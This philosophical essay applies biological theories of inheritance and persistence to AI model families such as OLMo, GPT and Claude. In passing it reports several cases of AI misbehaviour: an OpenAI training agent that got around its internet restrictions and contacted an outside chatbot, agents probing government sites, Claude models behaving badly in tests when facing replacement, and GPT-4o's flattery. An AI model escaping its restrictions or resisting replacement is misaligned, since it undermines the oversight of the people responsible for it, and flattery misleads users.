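
To predict which open model will spread, it can be enough to know how often developers build on each one. Suppose a website hosts 100 models derived from base A and 900 derived from base B. Each month, developers add 10% to A's total and 5% to B's. A catches up after t months, where

100 × 1.10ᵗ = 900 × 1.05ᵗ, so t = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 47.

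This calculation does not involve data collection or pretraining, which each base went through before the spread began. The cycle account adds little here, since exact copies are not new generations and a model could reach a million computers without completing another cycle. Post-training cycles do occur along the way, but the shared weights directly explain why all of A's descendants have the same factual knowledge and the same gaps.

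Copying also explains how traits can spread without being selected themselves, which biologists call hitchhiking. If developers choose model A because its licence is generous, its odd behaviours carry over into every fine-tuned version that does not remove them.

The calculation takes the rates of 10% and 5% as given. Developers might prefer A for its quality, price, size or fame, and some of those depend on how its developer trained it.

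### Successors that start from random weights

OLMo 3 resembles OLMo 2 although the two share no weights. Part of the resemblance comes from copied files. Both models split text into the same tokens because Ai2 reused the tokenizer, and considering the whole training cycle would not explain this any better.

OLMo 3 can follow instructions, as OLMo 2 could, but it is harder to find a file that explains why. Ai2 pretrained a new base model on a new mix of text, and the ability reappeared. It depends on pretraining followed by post-training, and neither stage would have produced it alone.

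Godfrey-Smith thinks Griffiths and Gray are right that the life cycle explains how each generation rebuilds complex structures. In his view, replicators explain only how *differences* pass from parents to offspring. A thumb recurs in every human generation, but it is not a replicator, because a change to a parent's thumb does not reappear in the child's. Likewise, the cycle explains why every OLMo model can follow instructions, and something copied may explain why OLMo models split text differently from Qwen models.

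An advocate of replicators can answer that the recipe, code and data together are the family's genome and the weights are its body, which would explain why each generation grows new weights. This is a good answer, but in the spread of open models the weights were the replicator. The same weights file can therefore be a body in one lineage and inherited material in another, and researchers would have to decide which it is in each case by looking at what the next model started from.

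Ai2 has published enough to test whether the files are sufficient. An outside group could train a model from OLMo 3's published data, code and settings, on its own machines and without advice from the team. If the result differed from OLMo 3 no more than two of Ai2's own runs with different random seeds differ, the files would account for nearly all of the resemblance. A more demanding test would let each group build a successor as it saw fit. If the outsiders' next model resembled OLMo much less than Ai2's did, some of what makes an OLMo model would have to come from the team's judgement and habits, which the files don't contain. The cost makes this unlikely at full size, but small models would be enough for a first attempt.

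### Selection without replicators

Both sides so far disagree about which things are replicators but assume that evolution needs them. Godfrey-Smith rejects that assumption. Following Lewontin, he argues that the three conditions for selection are enough without replicators. He also argues that inheritance requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than pairs chosen at random from the population, whatever the mechanism.

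An invented example shows how weak this requirement is. One family's model writes answers of 100 words on average, and another's writes answers of 300. Their successors write 150 and 250 words, because each developer moves partway towards what other companies do. No successor has its parent's answer length, so nobody has copied the trait. But if the long-winded family leaves three successors and the other leaves one, the successors average

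(3 × 250 + 150)/4 = 225 words,

up from 200 among the parents. Selection has changed the population. With exact copying the average would have been 250. The gap between the successors is half the gap between the parents, so this trait has a heritability of 0.5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, replication is the special case in which heritability is 1, provided the environment adds no variation.

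On Godfrey-Smith's argument, the change from one model to a successor that shares none of its weights can count as evolution even if no file was copied. But the new model must resemble its predecessor more than it resembles other families' models. If every developer trained on the same web text and adopted the same methods, each model might closely resemble its predecessor but resemble rivals' models just as closely. There would then be no heredity between families for selection to act on, even if every developer copied its files faithfully.

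Griffiths and Gray describe evolution as the replication of life cycles. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard to see how that works with sexual reproduction, since Dawkins's point that a whole combination of genes never recurs also applies to whole cycles. A model distilled from R1 onto a Qwen base has the same difficulty, because neither parent alone is responsible for its overall resemblance to them. Godfrey-Smith's argument suggests that Griffiths and Gray could avoid the problem by saying that life cycles reproduce, with offspring resembling their parents, instead of saying that they replicate.

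Godfrey-Smith also describes cases where looking for a replicator stops being useful. Birdsong is still close to replication. A young bird hears a song, stores it in its brain and later sings it to other birds. The song alternates between sound and connections between nerve cells, and a change in either form can pass to the next bird. But if more causes join in, and each can alter the result, there may be no one thing to call the replicator, and the whole network of causes transmits the variation.

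Like the song, ChatGPT's goblin habit changed form, passing between the model's weights and its written answers. A filter could change it in the answers and a reward in the weights. The causes could be at least partly separated, since OpenAI could name the main ones. But finding out whether to remove the text, the reward or the weights would be more useful than asking which was the "real" replicator.

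### Parts of the parent in the offspring

Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, criticizes both Griffiths and Gray and their critics. He argues that Griffiths and Gray never explain what it means for a whole developmental system to replicate. If it means only that the system's properties reappear in its offspring, they have described a correlation between parents and offspring but not the process that produces it. He thinks extending the list of replicators, as Sterelny and his colleagues did, doesn't help, because it keeps the replicator concept that caused the problem.

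Griesemer replaces the replicator with the "reproducer". In Godfrey-Smith's summary, reproduction on this view requires material overlap, meaning that part of the parent's material becomes part of the offspring, but it doesn't require similarity. For example, an egg cell is part of the mother before it becomes part of her offspring.

Taken literally, the requirement excludes every AI model. When a company copies weights to a new machine, the original stays on the old disk and no matter passes between them. The same is true when a model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch. A looser reading would count the weights as the parent's parts. A fine-tuned model would then be an offspring, but OLMo 3 would not be an offspring of OLMo 2.

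Griesemer distinguishes resources that develop, which are made from materials that themselves reproduce, from resources that organisms construct out of available materials. The cells of a body are an example of the first kind, and a turtle's nest made from beach sand is an example of the second. OLMo 3's base model, trained from random weights on collected text, looks more like the nest. One nest is not the parent of the next, even though successive nests can resemble each other closely and a turtle lineage may improve them.

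Godfrey-Smith objects that requiring material overlap would also exclude retroviruses such as HIV. An infected cell copies the virus's genetic sequence from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and makes a new coat for each virus. No part of the old RNA becomes part of the new virus, yet biologists do not doubt that these viruses form lineages and evolve. A successor trained from scratch on text that its predecessor wrote is similar, since whatever it inherits passes through another medium. I find the objection convincing about evolution, but it leaves open whether growth from a part of the parent is still a distinct and important way of making offspring.

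An egg cell is both a piece of its parent and a simple beginning from which the whole animal has to grow, so it satisfies both Griesemer's requirement of material overlap and Griffiths and Gray's requirement that each cycle rebuild its structures. Model developers have to choose between the two, because a model trained from existing weights inherits parts of the old one but rebuilds very little, while a model trained from random weights rebuilds everything but inherits no parts.

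## Deciding whether a model family has persisted

OLMo 3 uses none of OLMo 2's weights, yet Ai2 presents the two as one family. Griffiths and Stotz describe a life cycle as running from conception to death, so no single cycle can last from one model to the next.

A model family could persist as a lineage, in which each training cycle helps to start the next, or as a pattern that the cycles repeat. If Ai2 replaced its methods one at a time until nothing of the first recipe was left, the lineage would be unbroken but the pattern would be gone. If two companies arrived at the same recipe independently, they would share a pattern but not a lineage.

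In *The metaphysics of evolution*, the philosopher Dupré (2017) compares a mountain with a storm. A mountain lasts because nothing much happens to it. The Great Red Spot, a storm on Jupiter that astronomers have watched for centuries, lasts because fast winds keep circulating around it, and it would soon break up if they stopped. We look for an explanation when a mountain changes, but with a storm we need to explain why it is still there. Dupré thinks living things persist as the storm does, because an organism that stops taking in energy dies.

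A file of weights is like a mountain. It lasts because nobody changes it, though someone has to maintain the disk. If the training cycle is what persists, a model family is more like a storm, which lasts only while its activity continues. The family would end if nobody trained another model, even if every existing file survived.

### Following a line of descent

Griffiths and Stotz take their account of identity partly from the philosophers Alexandre Guay and Thomas Pradeu, who argue that we should first choose a process to follow. The individual is then whatever that process passes through. If we follow growth, we count a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as one animal, while if we follow reproduction, we get a lineage of butterflies.

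Descent alone is too broad a test of whether models belong to the same family. It groups OLMo 2 with OLMo 3, because the later cycle drew on the earlier one's tokenizer, tests and methods. But it also groups GPT-3 with Claude, because Anthropic's founders brought know-how from building GPT-3, and hardly anyone would call Claude a GPT model.

Dupré asks how closely the members of a lineage are connected. In a sexual species, reproduction connects mates to each other as well as parents to offspring, so a useful gene can spread through the whole population. In an asexual species, ancestry is the only connection, so any member with a new mutation could found a new species, and nothing in the lineage determines which members to count as founders. Dupré concludes that asexual species can evolve but are not individuals.

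Many people fine-tune the same open model, publish their copies and never exchange anything again. Each copy with a new habit could be the start of a new family, and whether it counts as one depends only on what people choose to call it.

Models from one developer usually have more connections with each other than the scattered descendants of an open model do. Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 by distilling the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which links two members of the same generation. A developer also tends to put its models through the same safety tests, post-train them with the same staff, and collect feedback on all of them through one product. Dupré treats integration as a matter of degree, and by his standard such a family has a better claim to be an individual. He considers species that look after their young for a long time more integrated, because parents can teach the young and influence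 how they develop, and he thinks humans may be the most integrated species we know.

Species also exclude outsiders, for example because their members recognise their own kind when they mate. Developers do something similar when they keep their weights private or forbid customers from training rival models on their output. Neither barrier is complete. Related species often hybridise, and DeepSeek's V3 learned from web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Dupré does not think vague boundaries are a problem for a process, since nobody expects a thunderstorm to have a precise edge.

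He adds that a species name can work as a label for sorting things, whether or not the species is an individual. "OLMo" could likewise mean any model that Ai2 releases with certain abilities and a certain degree of openness. That would be enough for a programmer choosing a model, but a researcher couldn't use it to judge whether a fault in one model is likely to turn up in the next.

### The song and the singers

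*Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (Doolittle and Inkpen, 2018) treats the pattern as what lasts. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, calls this idea "It's the song, not the singer". Two people's gut microbes (the singers) can belong to quite different species and still do much the same jobs (the song).

Soil microbes show how a process can continue after the main species performing it dies out. Some of them turn ammonia into nitrite, and others turn the nitrite into nitrate. If the main species doing the second step in a field died out, nitrite would build up. Any other microbes that could live on nitrite would then have plenty of food, so they would multiply and turn it into nitrate again. Although the nitrogen cycle has no offspring and nothing copies it, it lasts because each step produces something that organisms can live on by performing the next step.

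ChatGPT has recruited new performers in a similar way. It has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, among others. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it still has users and subscriptions, so it has a strong reason to replace the model. The training cycle also recruits performers. Employers replace engineers who leave, and each release produces complaints and usage records that are valuable only if somebody uses them to train another model.

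The difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the training cycle. Nearly every developer goes through the same five stages, so at that level GPT, Claude and OLMo all come from the same cycle. If the description includes the exact data mix and the order of the steps, then OLMo 3 comes from a different cycle than OLMo 2. The biology provides no rule for choosing the level of detail, but a useful description would fall somewhere in between and might mention, for example, that Ai2 publishes its data and tests new ingredients on small models first.

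#### Selection without offspring

Doolittle and Inkpen also want songs to be units of natural selection, and they explain this by differences in how long songs last instead of how many offspring they leave. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* illustrates how this could work with a population of things that never reproduce and could in principle last for ever. Some happen to acquire changes that make them less likely to die, and over time those changes become more common among the survivors.

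Suppose there are ten model families and no new ones are founded. Five have a steady income and a 10% chance of ending each year, while the other five lack a steady income and have a 20% chance. After five years, on average, 5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.0 of the first group and 5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.6 of the second will be left. The share of families with a steady income will have risen from half to nearly two thirds, although no family has produced another. This matters because frontier developers tend to replace each model with one successor, which leaves few differences in reproduction for ordinary selection to act on.

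Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* gives a reason for his doubts. If nothing replicates and mutates, selection may only be able to sort the variety that was there at the start, which can only shrink. In the example above, the ten families become fewer than five and none of them improves.

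In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) point out that selection by survival is close to a tautology, since whatever has survived must have had properties that allowed it to survive. They are discussing Doolittle's attempt to apply the idea to Gaia, the system formed by all life on Earth and its environment, which has no rivals or offspring. They think the idea begins to explain something if the things that persist also change while they last. Model families do change. A family that lasts ten years can gain better tests and more users, and either may help it last longer.

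Arthur and Wilkinson separate this from sequential selection, in which a single system passes through a series of states and the stable ones last longer. GPT-4o's flattering version is a small example of an unstable state, though it ended after four days because OpenAI chose to restore an earlier version.

An account can also combine persistence with copying. *Darwinizing Gaia* adds survival to Hull's scheme, in which the success or failure of an interactor affects which replicators continue. On this view, a model family would be the interactor, and its tokenizer, data and reward models would be replicators that keep being copied for as long as the family survives.

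### What else might stay the same

#### Weights

Identical weights are the easiest thing to check, and they determine much of a model's behaviour. A hospital that has tested a model for a year will want the same weights next year, not a later model in the same family. But the standard is far too strict for a family, because it would end the family at the first update. Under it, Composer would have had a new identity several times a day.

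#### Persona

The persona is the character that a model shows in its answers, including its tone, values and habits. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several things that an AI system could identify with. The others include the instance (one conversation), the weights, the collective of all copies running at once, and the lineage of successive versions. People seldom have to choose between such identities because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together, but their equivalents in a model are easily separated.

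Douglas and colleagues tested how models respond to different descriptions of what they are. They put one description in a model's system prompt, showed the model alternatives, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each. One test used seven descriptions: one based on weights, one based on character, and five controls, including a version of the weights description with contradictions added. The contradictory version scored far below the rest, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave it the lowest possible rating. The researchers suggest that predicting text is easier with a consistent picture of whoever is producing it.

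A researcher later extended the experiment by mixing contradictory versions of six descriptions with consistent ones. Five models gave 29,400 ratings over 4,200 trials. On average, every consistent description scored higher than its contradictory counterpart, which supports the original result. But when the system prompt contained a contradictory description, that description received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12. This was mostly due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred the contradictory description they had been given in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes found reasons to accept them. The researcher reported no margins of error, so the smaller differences between models may not be meaningful.

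A model's description of itself therefore depends a good deal on its prompt, so it is weak evidence of what has persisted. Anyone who thinks a family's identity lies in its persona would do better to measure the persona from outside. They could give both the old and new models the same few hundred conversations and test whether people who know the old model can tell the answers apart.

#### Purpose and standards

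Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offers the most exact of the rival criteria. He applies it to whole AI systems, such as a medical device or a chatbot with its interface, and treats the model as one part. A system has a technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. It also has a "trustworthiness profile", which is the list of commitments it has to keep, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on unequal error rates. Finally, it has a level, τ, which measures how well it is keeping them. A system x at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if its function and profile are the same and

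τₓ(t₁) = τₓ(t₂).

Ferrario gives a simple example in which accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. A system whose accuracy falls from 99% to 91% stays at level 1 and persists. A system whose accuracy falls from 91% to 89% drops to level 0.5 and does not persist, although it has changed much less. Ferrario expects designers to choose levels that small changes don't disturb, but on any scale with steps, a small change across a threshold will change the level.

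Ferrario tests the criterion on some awkward examples. Two machines sort parcels in the same warehouse with different models inside them. They do the same job under the same commitments and at the same level, so they count as identical *as sorting robots*. The management, which pays different amounts to maintain them, finds this hard to accept. In another example, a fitness app gives some users worse advice because of a bug, so engineers replace its model with a better one, and tests show that the app is back at its original level. Ferrario still says that the app did not persist. By the formula alone, it would seem to have persisted, since the function, profile and level all match. His verdict seems to rely on a further requirement that the app function properly throughout the time between the two points being compared, which the bug prevented.

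His approach fits regulated products well. A hospital may reasonably want to know whether the diagnostic tool it is using still counts as the one it approved. The approach fits model families less well because developers try to make each model better than the last. If OpenAI promised greater accuracy for a successor than for the current model, the profile would change and the successor would be a new system, so a family would end whenever its developer raised the standard it promised.

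#### Developer and name

Supporters go on following a football club even as its players, managers, grounds and owners change. A model family could persist in the same sense, as long as the same developer uses the same name for it. Companies and most customers already talk this way, and it has practical advantages. A customer's contract with OpenAI continues when OpenAI replaces a model, and somebody is still responsible if the new one goes wrong. But a shared name is weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

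### Five cases

The table applies the six candidates to five cases. The first four rows are about whether the family has persisted, and the last is about the retired model itself.

| Case | Lineage of cycles | Repeating pattern | Weights | Persona | Purpose and standards | Developer and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor trained from scratch by the same pipeline | Yes | Yes | No | Only if post-training produces it again | Yes, if it meets the same standards equally well | Yes |
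| New pipeline under an old name | Only if it grew out of the old one | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Open-weight family that forks | Yes, in both branches | In any branch that keeps the pipeline | Only in unaltered copies | In any branch that keeps it | In any branch that still meets the standards | Usually in one branch |
| Training pause | Yes, if the old cycle leads to another | Interrupted | Yes | Yes | Yes, while released models still work as promised | Yes |
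| Retired model whose weights are kept | No verdict on a single model | No verdict on a single model | Yes | Only when someone runs it | Not while it is switched off | The name may pass out of use |

The cycle does best in the first two rows. Suppose a developer's data filter removes most text in Welsh. The next model, trained from scratch with the same filter, will also be bad at Welsh, although it shares no weights with the first. Someone who looked only at the weights would have no reason to expect the same fault. Now suppose the developer closes its training team, licenses a rival's model and sells it under the old name. Most past experience of the family would not apply to the new model, although the name suggests it does. Both the lineage and the pattern would show that the family had ended, unless the old team's work had contributed something to the new model.

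The persona can be misleading in the second case. A developer could instruct the rival's model to copy the old one's tone, and users might not notice the change for weeks, but the new model's knowledge and its behaviour in rare situations would still come from the rival's training.

#### Forks

If two companies develop the same open weights in different directions, the lineage continues in both. For example, Cursor has built Composer on Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot is free to keep developing the same checkpoint. Both branches can be descendants of Kimi K2.5, but they cannot both be identical with it. Identity is transitive, so the branches would then have to be identical with each other, but they differ once each has learned something the other has not.

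The training cycle can show that both branches descend from the original and how much of the old pipeline each has kept. If they have kept equally much, it gives no reason to call one of them the real continuation. Biologists have the same problem when a population splits into two species, and some stop using the old name for either one. Ferrario's criterion avoids the problem by counting both branches as the same system if they do the same job to the same standard, like the two parcel sorters. That is enough for a customer who could use either branch, but it does not help a court decide who may use the name.

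#### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to other training, to evaluations, and to use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and the outcome was still open at the start of October.

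The pause left the GPT family's weights, persona and name unchanged, but it stopped the training cycle that keeps the family going. A stopped cycle doesn't necessarily end a lineage. A eucalypt population may go decades between fires, with few new seedlings, and still survive because the trees and their stored seed can start another generation. OpenAI likewise still had its weights, data, code and staff. In its earlier pause in August, OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, then carried on, so that pause did not end the lineage.

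If the September pause went on for years, the question would be harder, because the developer might lose its know-how even if it kept its files. In the 2000s the US government needed more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, so making it again took years. A developer that stopped training for ten years might likewise find that new staff could not get its recipe to work. The family would not have ended on any particular day, and we might not know whether it had ended until someone tried to train a successor.

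A pause can also change the training cycle that resumes. If OpenAI's new safeguards alter how it runs reinforcement learning, the next cycle will differ from the last, and later cycles will probably inherit the difference. The lineage would persist with a somewhat different pattern, as usually happens between generations.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them objected, under the slogan "keep4o" and in a petition with thousands of signatures. Some used the model for creative writing, and others regarded it as a friend or a partner. OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's eagerness to agree had contributed to suicides,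 so critics partly blamed the same warmth that some users missed.

Judged by the training cycle, the family was doing well. OpenAI had newer models in service, had used what it learned from GPT-4o's admirers to make them warmer, and had added settings that let users choose a friendlier style. Doolittle might say that the song was continuing with new singers, but the people who objected cared about GPT-4o itself.

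They need not have been confused about what persists. Someone whose dog dies knows that the breed will continue and that a puppy from the same parents may be very like the old dog. Neither fact is much comfort, because their affection was for one animal. Similarly, once Lorenz's goose Martina had become attached to him, another keeper equally good with geese could not have replaced him.

It is less obvious what GPT-4o's users were attached to. It probably wasn't one set of weights, since OpenAI had updated the model several times under the same name, including the flattering version of April 2025, and most users kept using it. The persona is a better candidate, because users talked about the model's warmth and the way it phrased things. Shared history also mattered to some, and that is partly stored outside the model. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and use them in later conversations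 with a different model, so a successor may have some of the shared history but a different persona.

GPT-4o also stayed available for the time being to software developers, whose programs could call it through OpenAI's API. So the retirement removed the model from the place where its admirers knew it, but the model still existed. For someone attached to a persona in a familiar setting, that could be a real loss all the same.

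Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about later models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave fairly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model.

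One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights of retired models was safety. In test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. If a model's behaviour depends partly on how it interprets retirement, keeping the weights could make such behaviour less likely, because retirement would be reversible. Anthropic also mentioned users who value particular models, researchers who want to study old ones, and the possibility that the models have interests.

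Dupré would probably not count stored weights as a living process, since nothing is happening to them. Ferrario compares an AI system that has stopped working properly with a watch in pieces on a table. The gears make up the watch but are not the same thing as it, and he holds that reassembling them produces a different watch. If the same holds for a retired model, running its old weights again would produce a new system that only resembled the one people remembered.

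That seems too strict for a file that has not changed. A seed is a better comparison. In 2005 researchers in Israel planted a date seed about 2,000 years old, found at Masada, and it grew into a palm. The plant in the seed had been alive throughout but had done almost nothing. A retired model can return more easily than a seed, as Claude Opus 3 did. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, with its old manner more or less intact.

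A model restored from its stored weights after ten years would have no information about the intervening decade, and its users' saved conversations might be gone. But somebody who misses that particular model has a better chance of getting it back from the stored weights than from a successor, however well developers have kept up the family's training cycle.
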